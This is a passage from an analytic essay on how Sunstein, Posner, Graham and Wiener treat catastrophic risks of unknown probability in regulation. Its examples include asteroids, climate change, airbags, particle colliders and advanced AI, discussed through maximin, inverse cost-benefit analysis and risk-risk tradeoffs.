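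Sunstein's other example is a society that faces 40 hazards. Twenty of them could each cause a catastrophe, with unknown probability. The other 20 have known probabilities, from 1 to 90 percent, and their outcomes are bad or extremely bad but not catastrophic. The society can eliminate any hazard, but only at a high price. Sunstein thinks that under maximin, the society should spend a great deal on each of the 20 possible catastrophes. But it might run out of money after eliminating one, leaving nothing for a hazard that is 90 percent likely to do extreme harm.

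If the 20 catastrophes are equally bad and the society can afford to eliminate only one, the worst possible outcome stays the same however it spends the money. Strict maximin therefore gives it no reason to prefer eliminating a catastrophe to doing nothing. Regulators who apply the rule to one hazard at a time will not notice this, and may spend the whole budget on the first catastrophe they consider.

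Some theorists would avoid maximin by treating unknown probabilities as equal, which is called the principle of insufficient reason. Under this principle, the cautious option, which yields 10 or −5, has an expected value of 2.5, and the bold option, which yields 15 or −6, has an expected value of 4.5. Sunstein considers the principle arbitrary, because having no information about the odds is not a reason to think them equal. The probabilities also depend on how the possibilities are listed. The chance of catastrophe is one-half if the list is "catastrophe or no catastrophe" but one-third if it is "catastrophe, minor harm or no harm".

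Sunstein reported two surveys of students, in which 63 percent of 71 respondents and 85.5 percent of 173 rejected maximin. These results suggest that a government following maximin would be more cautious than many of its citizens. They do not show that the citizens are right, and Sunstein notes that studies of people's intuitions may reveal little about what rationality requires.

### How the price changes the evidence required

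Sunstein's exception depends partly on what the precaution would cost. He would accept one costing each country $10 million against a climate catastrophe to which nobody can assign a probability. If the precaution would halve living standards, he might insist on a demonstrable probability that was not so low.

The first price comes to about $2 billion for the whole world, while halving living standards would cost about $60 trillion a year. If the catastrophe would kill 200 million people, valued as before at $6 million each, a $2 billion precaution that removed the danger would break even at a probability of one in 600,000. A precaution that halved living standards for a single year would break even at 5 percent. Almost any threat that Gardiner would call realistic might exceed the first probability, but regulators need evidence about a threat's odds to be confident that it exceeds the second.

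Sunstein thus demands more evidence as the cost of precautions rises, much as breakeven analysis would suggest. But this considerably weakens the strongest version of his principle. Maximin was supposed to guide regulators who had no probabilities, yet he requires a probability before taking the most expensive precautions. In those cases, maximin doesn't help a regulator who cannot supply one, however terrible the catastrophe.

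Sunstein does not say at what price the requirement changes. For the hardest cases, he writes that no simple rule is defensible and that "nothing in decision theory can specify that judgment."

### Artificial intelligence

By 2024 artificial intelligence had become one of Sunstein's main examples. He notes that some people think it creates an uncertain risk of catastrophe, including human extinction. He argues that if aggressive measures against these dangers make sense, one reason is that the dangers are potentially catastrophic and too little is known to assign probabilities to the worst cases. This argument repeats, almost word for word, a sentence about global warming in *Laws of Fear*.

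The sentence is conditional, but elsewhere in the article he clearly doubts that the odds are knowable. He asks whether the probability that artificial intelligence will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. He says people who derive probabilities from past frequencies cannot answer, and he asks what basis anyone working from degrees of belief would have for an answer, a question he calls rhetorical. He is also unimpressed by the argument that artificial intelligence will be safe because earlier technologies did not cause horrific harm. John Maynard Keynes described this habit of treating the past as a guide to an unknown future and thought it liable to collapse.

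Sunstein says that eliminating the worst cases would also forfeit "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more." In his view, regulators should consider the best cases as well, which "may promise miracles." Where the uncertainty is bounded, a technology's benefits may exceed its costs. For example, he thinks it would be a mistake to ban certain uses of artificial intelligence if they would cost $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion.

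Advanced artificial intelligence fits Rawls's conditions for maximin poorly. The odds may be unknown and the worst case unacceptable, but people care a great deal about the gains they would lose by forgoing the technology. On Sunstein's account of when maximin makes most sense, those gains are a strong argument against using it to stop the technology altogether.

Yet Sunstein ends the article by favoring caution. When the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to "wait and learn," he considers "strong protective measures" reasonable, and he includes artificial intelligence among his examples. If society ends up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it." This is compatible with his warning about lost gains as long as the measures don't aim to eliminate the worst case regardless of the benefits lost. A costly safety requirement that left most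 of the benefits intact would be consistent with both the warning and the call for strong measures, but a permanent ban would be much harder to defend.

Sunstein offers no test for when waiting is imprudent, though much depends on it. Waiting allows time for research, which can turn ignorance into uncertainty and uncertainty into risk. In principle, an agency would weigh that benefit against the disadvantages of waiting, but Sunstein doubts that it usually could, because it would lack the information it was waiting for.

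## Posner on threats to human survival

Richard Posner, one of the founders of the economic analysis of law, argues in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that governments should do much more about a few extreme dangers. He uses cost-benefit analysis even when nobody knows the odds, a situation in which Sunstein turns to maximin. Posner works out what probability of catastrophe a government's existing budget implies, then asks whether that probability is believable.

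### Which catastrophes count

According to Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, Posner counts as catastrophes only events that would threaten all human survival or all life on Earth. This definition excludes the influenza pandemic of 1918–19, which killed 20 to 40 million people, and the 200 million deaths in Sunstein's example. Center for Effective Government's *Cost-benefit has its limits* (2005) excerpts an article by the law professor Lisa Heinzerling, who describes these catastrophes as events that pose "a small but plausible risk of extinction" for humanity.

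Posner sorts possible threats to human survival into natural disasters, scientific accidents, unintended effects of economic activity, and deliberate attacks. He studies one of each closely: asteroid impacts, a particle accelerator accident, abrupt global warming, and bioterrorism. In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) explains that Posner quickly sets aside most other threats. He considers some too small, including earthquakes, volcanoes, and natural pandemics, and thinks others would become real threats only after decades of scientific advance.

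Posner doesn't keep to this definition. In a March 2005 talk, summarized in Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), he included events that threaten "very large parts" of the world's population. Later that year, in Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, he listed the 1918 influenza as a catastrophic risk. Two of his four dangers, as he describes them, also fall outside the strict definition. The bioterrorist attack he describes kills 100 million Americans, less than 2 percent of the world's population, and the abrupt warming permanently reduces economic output by 20 percent. Parson finds it unclear how a loss that small passed Posner's initial screening.

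### The modest version of the precautionary principle

Posner dismisses the original precautionary principle as "too squishy" and proposes a "modest version of the precautionary principle." As Parson summarizes it, the argument starts from evidence that extra wealth does little for people who are already rich. Happiness is only weakly associated with wealth. As incomes rise, people spend more on positional goods, which they value largely because they have more or better ones than others do, so nobody gains much when everyone gets richer. People also dislike gambling with years of healthy life. Posner concludes that raising consumption above the level of today's rich countries is unlikely to justify any accompanying increase in catastrophic risk.

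This version changes how analysts count benefits. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts everything consumers would pay for a risky technology's products as a benefit. Posner would discount that sum when the consumers are already rich. To apply the discount, the analyst needs some reason to think the technology increases the danger of catastrophe, but does not need to know how large the increase is.

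Taken literally, the rule would reject a large gain in wealth because of a minuscule increase in risk, which makes it close to the strong precautionary principle that Sunstein attacked. Posner is more flexible in his own calculations, where he weighs small risks against benefits. The argument also does not apply to growth in poor countries, where extra consumption still makes a great difference, or to medicines that lengthen healthy life.

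Parson thinks Posner may well be right about consumption, but considers the modest version barely less vague than the principle it replaces. Posner never defines the modest version precisely or states clearly when he is using it. Parson suggests it may be hidden in the estimates of costs and benefits throughout the book.

### Inferring the odds from the budget

When the odds of a catastrophe are roughly known, Posner uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), he supposes that a tsunami kills 250,000 people once a century, or 2,500 a year on average. A warning system would be worth its moderate cost, but moving people away from the coast usually would not, because the annual cost of protection has to be compared with the annual expected loss, not the whole loss from one disaster.

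Posner proposes inverse cost-benefit analysis for catastrophes whose probability is unknown, and explains it in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). If a government spends *C* to prevent a loss *L*, Posner treats *C* as the government's implicit estimate of the expected loss, which gives a probability of *P* = *C*/*L*. Spending $1 billion to avert a $100 billion disaster, for example, implies a probability of 1 percent. If independent evidence suggests the true probability is much higher, the government may be spending too little.

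This is the formula for the breakeven probability, applied to an existing budget instead of a proposed precaution.

Posner's strongest example is asteroids. When he wrote, NASA was spending about $4 million a year on mapping large asteroids that might hit Earth. An asteroid 10 kilometers across would kill most or all of humanity. Posner values this loss at $600 trillion by assigning $50,000 to each life and counting the six billion people then alive plus, arbitrarily, six billion future people. Dividing $4 million by $600 trillion gives an implied probability of one in 150 million a year. The actual probability is about one in 75 million a year, so by this test NASA should have been spending only about twice as much.

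The test gives a very different result for a two-kilometer asteroid, which might kill 1.5 billion people. Posner values each life at $2 million, for a total loss of $3 quadrillion. Dividing the $4 million budget by that loss gives an implied probability of one in 750 million. The actual probability is about one in 250,000, which is 3,000 times higher. At that probability, the expected loss is 6,000 lives a year, worth $12 billion, compared with the $4 million budget.

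The table applies the method to three of Posner's four dangers. The spending and loss figures are his, and the estimates in the last column are Parson's.

| Disaster | Annual spending | Loss | Implied annual probability | Estimated annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km asteroid | $4 million | $600 trillion | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 2 km asteroid | $4 million | $3 quadrillion | 1 in 750 million | 1 in 250,000 |
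| Bioterrorist attack killing 100 million Americans | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 (a guess) |
| Abrupt global warming | $1.7 billion | $67 trillion | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 100,000 to a few in 10,000 |

The two asteroid rows absurdly imply that the death of a quarter of humanity is five times as costly as the death of everyone. This happens because Posner cuts the value of a life to $50,000 when the probability of death is below one in a million. He reasons that people tend to ignore such small risks and that studies of the value of life do not cover them. Parson calls this reduction the "strangest proposal" Posner makes and finds none of Posner's reasons remotely persuasive.

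Wiener reports that Posner concedes that economic theory doesn't support the lower figure, but uses it to show that precautions are justified even at a very low value of life. This argument works for asteroids, because the budget is too small by a factor of two even at the lower figure. At $2 million per life, extinction would cost $24 quadrillion, and the budget would be too small by a factor of 80. But the lower figure would be a poor guide for a government deciding which catastrophe to prevent first.

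### How much to spend

Posner warns that a gap between the implied and actual probabilities is "just a clue" that the level of spending is wrong, because the right level depends on what additional money would achieve. If a disaster has an expected cost of $10 billion and spending $1 billion reduces that to $500 million, a second $1 billion would be a bad investment because it could save at most another $500 million.

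Parson supposes that each 1 percent increase in spending reduces the probability of disaster by *s* percent. The best level of spending is then *s* times the expected loss (*P* × *L*), so Posner's formula gives the right answer only if *s* is 1. If *s* is 0.1, the government should spend a tenth of the expected loss. It should spend nothing to prevent even a terrible disaster if nothing can reduce the probability.

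This objection hardly affects the case for spending more on two-kilometer asteroids. The $4 million budget would be about right only if doubling it reduced the danger by about 0.02 percent. The case for spending more on bioterrorism is less clear. Posner supposes that the existing $2 billion budget might already have cut the annual probability of an attack from one in 100 to one in 10,000. The remaining expected loss would be $100 billion, but more spending might not reduce it at all. It could even increase the danger, because more people would learn how to mount a biological attack.

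For such cases, Posner's book also uses a method called tolerable windows, which looks for a range of spending that is clearly justified instead of a single best amount. For the disaster with an expected cost of $10 billion, the first $1 billion of spending saves $9.5 billion, so it would be worthwhile even if the estimate of the savings were nine times too high. The second $1 billion is clearly wasteful. A regulator can act on this without knowing the exact best amount.

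Posner would also limit annual spending, even on preventing human extinction, because crash programs are expensive. Building an asteroid defense in one year would cost much more than building it over ten, and a government that spreads out the work can use what it learns as it goes.

Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a report on the 2005 talk, objects that Posner counts only direct spending, although intelligence work, military operations and medical research also protect people from bioterrorism. The magazine's writer guesses that total spending implies a probability of between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. With a loss of $1 quadrillion, that would mean spending $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, which seems far too much. The objection still matters because the implied probability depends on which budgets the analyst includes.

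Inverse cost-benefit analysis is less useful when an activity itself creates the danger and the obvious precaution is to stop it. Posner's example is the heavy-ion collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which some physicists thought had a tiny chance of turning the Earth into a small, extremely dense sphere. He has to choose a probability himself and picks one in 10 million a year, which makes the expected cost of extinction $60 million a year. Adding the costs of building and running the collider brings the total above $250 million a year, his "wild guess" at the value of the research. If he used European physicists' upper limit of one in 500 million instead, the collider would pass the same test. His conclusion therefore depends on two very uncertain numbers, the risk and the value of the research.

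### Abrupt global warming

Posner is not very worried about gradual warming, because he expects science to provide cheap, clean energy before the worst effects arrive. He worries more about a sudden change like the one that, by his account, raised global temperatures about 14 degrees Fahrenheit in roughly a decade around 11,000 years ago. He writes that "no probability, high or low, can be assigned to such a catastrophe." Yet he recommends a stiff tax on carbon dioxide emissions, and in his 2005 talk he said the annual probability must be higher than the one implied by federal spending, a comparison he has no basis for if no probability can be assigned.

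The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff considers this the weakest part of Posner's main argument. In *Thinking about the indeterminate* (Issues in Science and Technology), he asks how anyone can know that society is doing too little about some risks when nobody knows how big they are. Bostrom (2009) notes that Posner gives no number for the overall risk of human extinction and calls it only "significant."

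Posner could answer that this is really a case of bounded uncertainty, in which he would need evidence only for the lower limit. The evidence for abrupt warming was not strong enough. Parson adds about $3 billion of technology spending that Posner omitted and assumes that the disaster is a few decades away, which raises the implied probability to about one in 10,000 a year. This lies within the range that Parson draws from surveys of experts and other evidence, so by Posner's own test the spending might have been about right. (The book gives the original implied probability as one in 388,000, which Parson identifies as an arithmetic error.)

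Posner also defends early action with the idea of option value, the amount worth paying now to keep a choice open until more is known. In his example, there is a 70 percent chance that warming will cause a $1 trillion loss in 20 years, and society will learn in ten years whether it will. Controls costing $500 billion would prevent the loss even if governments waited until then to impose them. Waiting is cheaper than imposing the controls now because there is a 30 percent chance they will prove unnecessary. At Posner's discount rate of 3 percent, the expected cost of waiting is about $260 billion in today's money.

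Now suppose that governments spend $100 billion today on milder limits, which speed up technical progress and halve the later cost of controls. The expected later cost falls by about $130 billion, so the early spending is worthwhile. (Posner's own figures are somewhat different because he makes mistakes in discounting, but he reaches the same conclusion.)

The example depends heavily on its 70 percent chance of loss. If the chance were below about 54 percent, the early limits would cost more than they saved. Posner adds that warming might strike before the ten years are up, when it would be too late to prevent it, and that given risk aversion early limits may be "an attractive insurance policy." But whether insurance is attractive depends on its price, and a government cannot work out how much to pay if it knows only that the probability is "not wholly negligible."

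Posner seems to have been even less willing to rely on probabilities when discussing terrorism. Healy (2005), in *Posner forgets himself again*, complains that in an online discussion he abandoned the cost-benefit methods that made him famous and treated radical uncertainty as beyond probabilistic analysis.

### Criticisms of the framework

Parson agrees with Posner that the four dangers deserve more attention and that there is a good case for doing more about each. His main criticism is that Posner develops his common method for all four in too little detail and applies it unevenly. The method works best for asteroids, where astronomers can estimate the odds and governments can reduce the danger by spending money. The other dangers require decisions about restricting research, regulating energy or limiting civil liberties, and a ratio of spending to loss is not much help there. On bioterrorism,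 Posner drops the method and relies on his judgment that civil libertarians exaggerate the harm of security measures.

The charge is fair. Even when the calculation succeeds, it shows only that a government should do more, not how much more or what it should do. Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, partly defends Posner by pointing out that he meant his policy proposals for discussion, not immediate action.

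Heinzerling argues that Posner undermines the method he defends, cost-benefit analysis. Posner admits that the probabilities are unknowable, that some benefits are incalculable and that people disagree about how much the future matters, but he still insists on a central role for the method. She thinks his book could be split into a very fine one on catastrophic risks and the limits of the usual methods, and a disappointing one in which he clings to them.

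Wiener replies to this kind of objection that cost-benefit analysis need not be perfect, only better than the alternatives. He also welcomes Posner's use of it to support new regulation, since critics often accuse the method of favoring inaction. Fischhoff defends a more limited role, in which economics informs decisions without dictating them. Posner's calculations for asteroids fit that role, but his verdict on the collider goes further than his numbers can support.

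*Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (Mises Daily, 2006), a libertarian review, calls the $600 trillion price of extinction perhaps the greatest unintentional *reductio ad absurdum* of Posner's school of economics. It also complains that all of Posner's remedies give more power to the state, although governments killed at least 170 million of their own people in the twentieth century. The reviewer would instead have the government stop paying for the collider, which no private company would have much reason to build.

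That solution works only for dangers that depend on public money. The reviewer considers a billionaire who builds a collider privately, and concedes that probably nobody should be allowed to impose even a one-in-100-billion chance of destroying the Earth, because the harm could not be limited to people who had consented. This rule is stricter than Posner's, which would permit the risk if the benefits were large enough.

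Wiener raises two problems that Posner leaves largely unresolved. One is how to set priorities, because the number of imaginable disasters grows without limit as the probability required for considering them falls toward zero. If extinction is also an infinite loss, preventing any one of these disasters could justify spending the whole budget, a problem related to Weitzman's (2009) dismal theorem. Posner avoids infinite losses by pricing extinction at $600 trillion, but he gives no rule for deciding which scenarios are plausible enough to consider. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2014) shows that even with a short list, evaluating each catastrophe in isolation can lead to bad policy.

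Wiener also objects that a precaution may cause a different catastrophe. For example, an attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into many pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. Posner mentions such effects briefly, but Wiener thinks it would be ironic to take unlikely disasters seriously and then ignore those that precautions might cause.

### Superintelligent machines

Posner discusses how superintelligent robots could "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us," and compares this to the film *The Matrix*, but he does not include it among his four main dangers. Parson attributes the omission to Posner's view that such machines would become a real threat only after decades of scientific advance. Peter (2005), in *Catastrophe*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, was disappointed that Posner gave artificial intelligence so little attention. Peter guessed that Posner did so because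 legal and economic expertise could do little to solve an engineering problem.

If Parson is right, Posner left these machines out because they were remote, not because the harm was too small or its probability unknown. Machines that killed everyone would meet even his strictest definition. He still saw reason to act on remote dangers. In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, a chapter of the 2004 book, he writes that the danger will be greater "several decades from now," which leaves time to prepare, but that "we must begin."

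More than two of those decades have passed, and leading AI companies are now openly trying to build superintelligent machines. Posner's reason for setting the danger aside no longer holds, so his framework should cover the danger if it is plausible.

Inverse cost-benefit analysis would be easy to apply to extinction by AI. At $2 million per life, extinction would again cost $24 quadrillion. If the world spent, say, $1 billion a year on preventing it, the implied annual probability would be one in 24 million. Anyone who thought the true probability was much higher would have a reason to look for further precautions, but would still need evidence that those precautions would work. Analysts would also have to decide which spending to count, since the same research may make a system both safer and more capable.

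But AI, like the collider, would itself create the danger, so its benefits matter too. If advanced AI brought net benefits of $1 trillion a year, they would equal the expected loss from an annual extinction risk of one in 24,000. At any higher risk, the expected loss would exceed the gain. Posner's modest version would give less weight to any part of the $1 trillion that came from more consumption by people in rich countries, but not to any part that came from better medicine or from growth in poor countries.

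Posner would not necessarily recommend banning an activity that failed this test. He opposed public funding for the collider because he doubted that it benefited society much. For fossil fuels, which have large benefits, he preferred a tax that would make the eventual remedy cheaper. He thought that waiting for more research on warming would probably have been right if emissions had not been practically irreversible. By the same reasoning, the case for restricting AI early depends heavily on whether governments could still control it after waiting to learn more about its dangers.

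## Graham and Wiener on precautions that create new risks

Wiener's complaint that Posner overlooked the dangers of precautions drew on a method he and John Graham had published ten years earlier in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a book they edited of case studies in which a measure against one danger created or increased another. They use "target risk" for the danger a regulator sets out to reduce and "countervailing risk" for the danger the measure adds.

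Neither man opposed regulation as such. Graham taught public health at Harvard for 17 years before he joined the White House, and Wiener helped negotiate the United Nations climate convention of 1992. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, Wiener (1998) considered it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm, but he thought regulators could do much better if they took side effects as seriously as doctors do.

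Graham and Wiener's method has no special rule for catastrophes. Wiener later added one, while Graham kept applying general tests to hazards of every size.

### Weighing one risk against another

Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, sums up the method in three steps. Regulators first look for all the important consequences of each option, including any harm it might cause. They then compare the risks, aiming to reduce the total, not just the target risk. Risks differ in when the harm arrives, who suffers it and how much anyone knows about it, so counting deaths is rarely enough. Finally, regulators look for a "risk-superior" option, which reduces both the target risk and the competing one.

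One of the book's case studies, by Graham and two colleagues, is about estrogen therapy. Doctors prescribed estrogen to women after menopause to prevent heart disease and osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, but the treatment could also cause cancer. A doctor using the method would estimate how many fractures and heart attacks the treatment would prevent and how many cancers it would cause. The better choice might be different for a woman with fragile bones than for one whose mother and sister had had breast cancer. A risk-superior treatment would protect the bones and heart without causing cancer.

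The comparison is only as reliable as the estimates on both sides. One expected benefit of estrogen was less heart disease, but in 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, found more heart disease among women who took estrogen with a second hormone, progestin. For those women, heart disease was another countervailing risk.

Wiener's 1998 article gives figures for a simpler case, the airbags that American regulators required in cars. Driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, or about one child for every five people saved. Regulators could have chosen weaker airbags, which would have killed fewer children but also saved fewer adults.

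Graham and Wiener draw such choices as points on a "risk protection frontier," a curve showing the most protection against one risk that society can get for each level of protection against the other. Suppose weaker passenger airbags would have saved 140 people and killed five children. Net lives saved would rise from 132 to 135, but the airbags would save 24 fewer people, so regulators would have to judge whether the change was an improvement. A new design that saved 170 people and killed two children would be better on both counts. The actual solution was also better on both counts. Children moved to the back seat, and manufacturers developed airbags that adjust to the occupant.

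Two governments can also target different risks and each regard its own policy as the cautious one. Graham (2002), in *Risk, Precaution, and Regulation*, gives the example of diesel cars. California set limits on soot and nitrogen dioxide so strict that manufacturers might have been unable to sell diesels there. European governments encouraged diesels because they use less fuel and so looked like a precaution against climate change.

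Graham and Wiener blame the neglect of side effects largely on how governments divide up their work. An agency with a narrow mission concentrates on its own target risk, and the people who suffer from the side effects may have no voice in its decisions. Graham and Wiener propose a "council of risk analysts" to look ahead and settle conflicts between agencies.

Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, object that analysts who use the method look for a regulation's accidental harms and ignore its accidental benefits, which makes regulation look worse than it is. Wiener replies that the 1995 book called for analysts to count both. The shutdowns during the Covid-19 pandemic, for instance, caused depression and hunger but also reduced air pollution. He also admitted in 1998 that some claims about countervailing risks were "no doubt exaggerated." Critics of asbestos removal,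 for example, sometimes counted all the dangers the workers faced, when they should have counted only the danger beyond what the workers would have faced in other jobs.

### Graham on catastrophe

Graham was more favorable to the precautionary principle in his first paper on the subject than in his later speeches. In *Decision-analytic refinements of the precautionary principle*, Graham (2001) finds that the principle has a sound basis in decision theory, particularly when the hazard is serious and the cost of protection is tolerable. He wanted to refine it for three situations: when the suspect exposure also has benefits, when the protective measure creates its own hazards, and when delaying action to do research is likely to lead to a better decision than acting promptly.

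Graham then ran the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews federal regulations for the White House, and gave three speeches on precaution between 2002 and 2004. None of them includes a separate rule for catastrophic or irreversible harm. He comes closest in the 2002 speech, where he recalls "scholarly predictions of a Malthusian global catastrophe" from his student days and says that some of the predictions of the time were wrong. In *The Perils of the Precautionary Principle*, a lecture at the Heritage Foundation, Graham (2003) similarly mentions "predictions of doom that have simply not materialized." In both remarks he warns about forecasts, but he doesn't say what a government should do if a forecast of catastrophe is credible.

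A catastrophe therefore has to pass the same tests as any other hazard. Graham doesn't number these tests but relies on three in the speeches: plausible evidence, the value of further research, and a proportionate cost.

### Plausible evidence

In the Heritage lecture, Graham warns that extreme precaution would divert regulators from "known or plausible hazards to speculative and ill-founded ones." His examples of false alarms include power lines and childhood leukemia, cell phones and brain cancer, and the artificial sweetener saccharin. They differ from real dangers, such as fine particles in the air, mainly in that independent scientists could not repeat the early findings.

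He does not insist on proof of harm before governments act, and he accepts that they could have prevented much of the harm from tobacco, lead and asbestos by acting on early signs of danger. He also cites, as a sign of progress, the European Commission's refusal to let Upper Austria ban genetically modified seeds. The Commission held that a government can invoke the precautionary principle only after someone has identified potentially dangerous effects that science cannot yet measure with enough certainty. By that standard, a catastrophe can qualify even if its odds are unknown, but only if someone has already identified the danger.

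Graham's test is difficult to apply to the largest disasters because of his account of how scientists confirm a hazard. He says that epidemiology was decisive for tobacco, lead and asbestos. Epidemiologists compare people who were exposed to something with people who weren't, so they need both victims and survivors, and they could never study human extinction this way. If Graham required replicated studies of actual harm, his test would exclude every extinction risk, even those with a well-understood cause. His word "plausible" suggests a looser test, but he doesn't explain what would make an unprecedented disaster plausible.

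The record of failed predictions is also weak evidence here. Thomas Malthus predicted in 1798 that population would outrun the food supply, and later generations could check whether he was right. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, so any list of past ones can contain only failures. Those failures do show that scholars sometimes overlook how people will adapt, as Malthus overlooked new technology. Graham counted himself among the mistaken forecasters because he had predicted that front-seat airbags would save 9,000 lives a year, and the true number was about 3,000.

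### The value of further research

Graham (2004), in *Risk and Precaution*, argues that governments don't need a new principle because economists already have the theories of option value and value of information. The value of information is what a decision-maker should be willing to pay to learn something before choosing. For example, Congress spent $50 million on research into power lines and cancer, and the studies found no consistent support for a link. Graham counts such research as a precaution.

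Analysts can apply the method to a catastrophe. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that a new technology has a flaw that would eventually kill 200 million people. The expected loss is 20,000 lives, or $120 billion at $6 million per life, so a $20 billion precaution that removed the danger would be worth its cost. But if $50 million of research could first establish whether the flaw existed, society would very probably learn that there was no flaw and that it did not need to spend the $20 billion.

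Waiting is then the better choice unless the disaster might strike before the researchers finish. In this example, acting at once is better if a real flaw would have more than about a one-in-six chance of causing the disaster during the wait. Graham's test can therefore support early action against a catastrophe, but only when research is slow compared with the danger or unlikely to settle the question.

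Option value, the value of keeping a choice available, can also count against a precaution, because a government that abandons a technology may find it hard to return to it later. Graham twice says that the United States should not "foreclose the advanced nuclear option." The country had almost stopped building nuclear plants after the accident at Three Mile Island, although he saw no evidence that the accident had significantly harmed public health.

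### A proportionate cost

Among the harms precaution can cause, Graham worries most about lost innovation. He asks audiences to imagine that in 1850 a government had refused to allow any new technology until its inventor proved it completely safe. He doubts that such a rule would have allowed electricity, the internal combustion engine or modern drugs. Delay can also kill people directly, as it did when American regulators became too strict about new medicines and held up effective treatments.

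The 1850 example is an effective argument against requiring every inventor to prove that an invention is safe. It does not show that a government should never stop a particular invention, because none of the technologies on Graham's list threatened to end civilization when it was new.

Graham's 2001 condition that the cost be "tolerable" is harder to interpret. If it means tolerable in proportion to the harm, a government could spend trillions of dollars to prevent a sufficiently likely catastrophe. If it means affordable without much hardship, the limit is the same for a catastrophe as for a moderately serious pollutant. Gardiner and Sunstein disagree in the same way about whether the cost of cutting emissions is small. Graham's support for cost-benefit analysis favors the first reading.

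### Circular A-4

In 2003 Graham's office put much of this approach into Circular A-4, its guide to regulatory analysis. For rules with annual economic effects of $1 billion or more, agencies must present a formal analysis of the uncertainty, using probabilities. If the science is too uncertain for that, they may describe several plausible scenarios without saying how likely each is. They may also defer the decision while they collect more data. The circular's section on "ancillary impacts" requires agencies to look for countervailing risks and side benefits.

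An agency facing a catastrophe with unknown odds can therefore report the worst case, but the circular contains no rule, such as maximin, for deciding how much weight to give it.

Other parts of the 2003 circular reduce the weight of distant or global disasters. Agencies normally discount future benefits at 3 and 7 percent a year, though they may add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations. Febrizio and colleagues explain that the 2023 edition set a default rate of 2 percent. Preventing a $1 trillion loss 100 years from now is worth about $138 billion today at 2 percent, $52 billion at 3 percent and just over $1 billion at 7 percent.

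The 2003 edition also tells agencies to focus on effects on people in the United States and to report effects abroad separately, while the 2023 edition recommended a global view. Because Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, an agency that left foreign deaths out of its main estimate would omit about 96 percent of the deaths from human extinction.

The 2003 edition of the circular is now in force again. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the Trump administration told Graham's former office to review deregulatory actions within 28 days instead of 90, and listed some benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify. The shorter deadline leaves reviewers little time to ask whether repealing a safety rule would increase a rare but serious danger. The circular's requirements on side effects still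 apply, but they were written on the assumption that someone would have time to check.

### Optimal precaution

Wiener calls his own standard optimal precaution. The 1998 article explains it by rejecting two simpler rules, "do no harm" and "ignore side effects." Regulators following "do no harm" could not have required airbags, because airbags kill some people. If they had ignored side effects, they would have had no reason to improve the passenger airbag after it killed 32 children.

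Wiener wants regulators to maximize the reduction in the target risk minus the increase in countervailing risks. They also have to decide how long to look for side effects. Analysis takes money and time, but too little of it leads to mistakes, so the best amount minimizes the combined burden of analysis and mistakes. The 2020 essay adds that regulators can use the value of information to decide which side effects are worth tracing. This is also his answer to the worry that considering every consequence will paralyze regulators.

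A mistake about a possible catastrophe could be so serious that extensive analysis is worthwhile, but the cost of prevention still matters. In his 2005 review of Posner, Wiener says the real question is whether the expected harm, with a premium for risk aversion, justifies that cost. He doesn't say how large the premium should be, so his standard is as open on this point as Sunstein's.

Optimal precaution usually favors what Wiener calls adaptive regulation, in which a government expects to revise its rules as it learns. Regulators might review a standard every five or ten years, or license a drug for a small group of patients first and widen its use if the results are good. Changing rules make it harder for companies to plan, and monitoring is expensive, so Wiener recommends this approach mainly where regulators are likely to learn a lot, and his exception for catastrophe applies to cases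 where they cannot.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

In the familiar "tragedy of the commons," people deplete a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each of them gains by taking more. Societies often solve this problem after they notice the damage. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) describes a different problem, in which people neglect and mismanage catastrophes that are too rare for them to learn from.

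He argues that the best reason for acting early against such catastrophes is "the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty." In the 2020 essay, he identifies these catastrophes as existential risks, which might end all life or civilization. He thinks they present the "strongest case for judicious ex ante precautions", meaning precautions taken before any harm has occurred. For regional disasters such as oil spills, by contrast, governments can combine prevention with lessons from past accidents.

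Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason for early action because it is so common. Scientists were uncertain about saccharin, but people could keep using it during the research, and the government could have restricted it later if the results had been bad. Astronomers know the odds of a large asteroid impact fairly well, but a society that waited for one before building defenses would not survive to build them.

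The table separates the two conditions, with examples from Graham, Wiener and Posner.

| | People can learn from the harm and adjust | The first occurrence could end civilization |
|---|---|---|
| Odds roughly known | Deaths from airbags | Impact of a 10 km asteroid |
| Odds unknown | Saccharin in the 1970s | Particle accelerator accident |

Sunstein's maximin rule is meant for catastrophes in the bottom row. Wiener's exception covers the right-hand column, including the asteroid, whose odds are known. It would probably not cover Sunstein's example of 200 million deaths, because most of humanity would survive and could prepare for the next disaster.

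People can learn about a catastrophe without suffering it, which makes Wiener's condition a matter of degree. He notes in the 2005 review that scientists can study past asteroid impacts and climate shifts but have no comparable record for an accelerator accident. The 2020 essay also recommends learning from near misses. So a danger likely to produce smaller accidents first is a weaker candidate for his exception than one that would arrive without warning, even if both could cause extinction.

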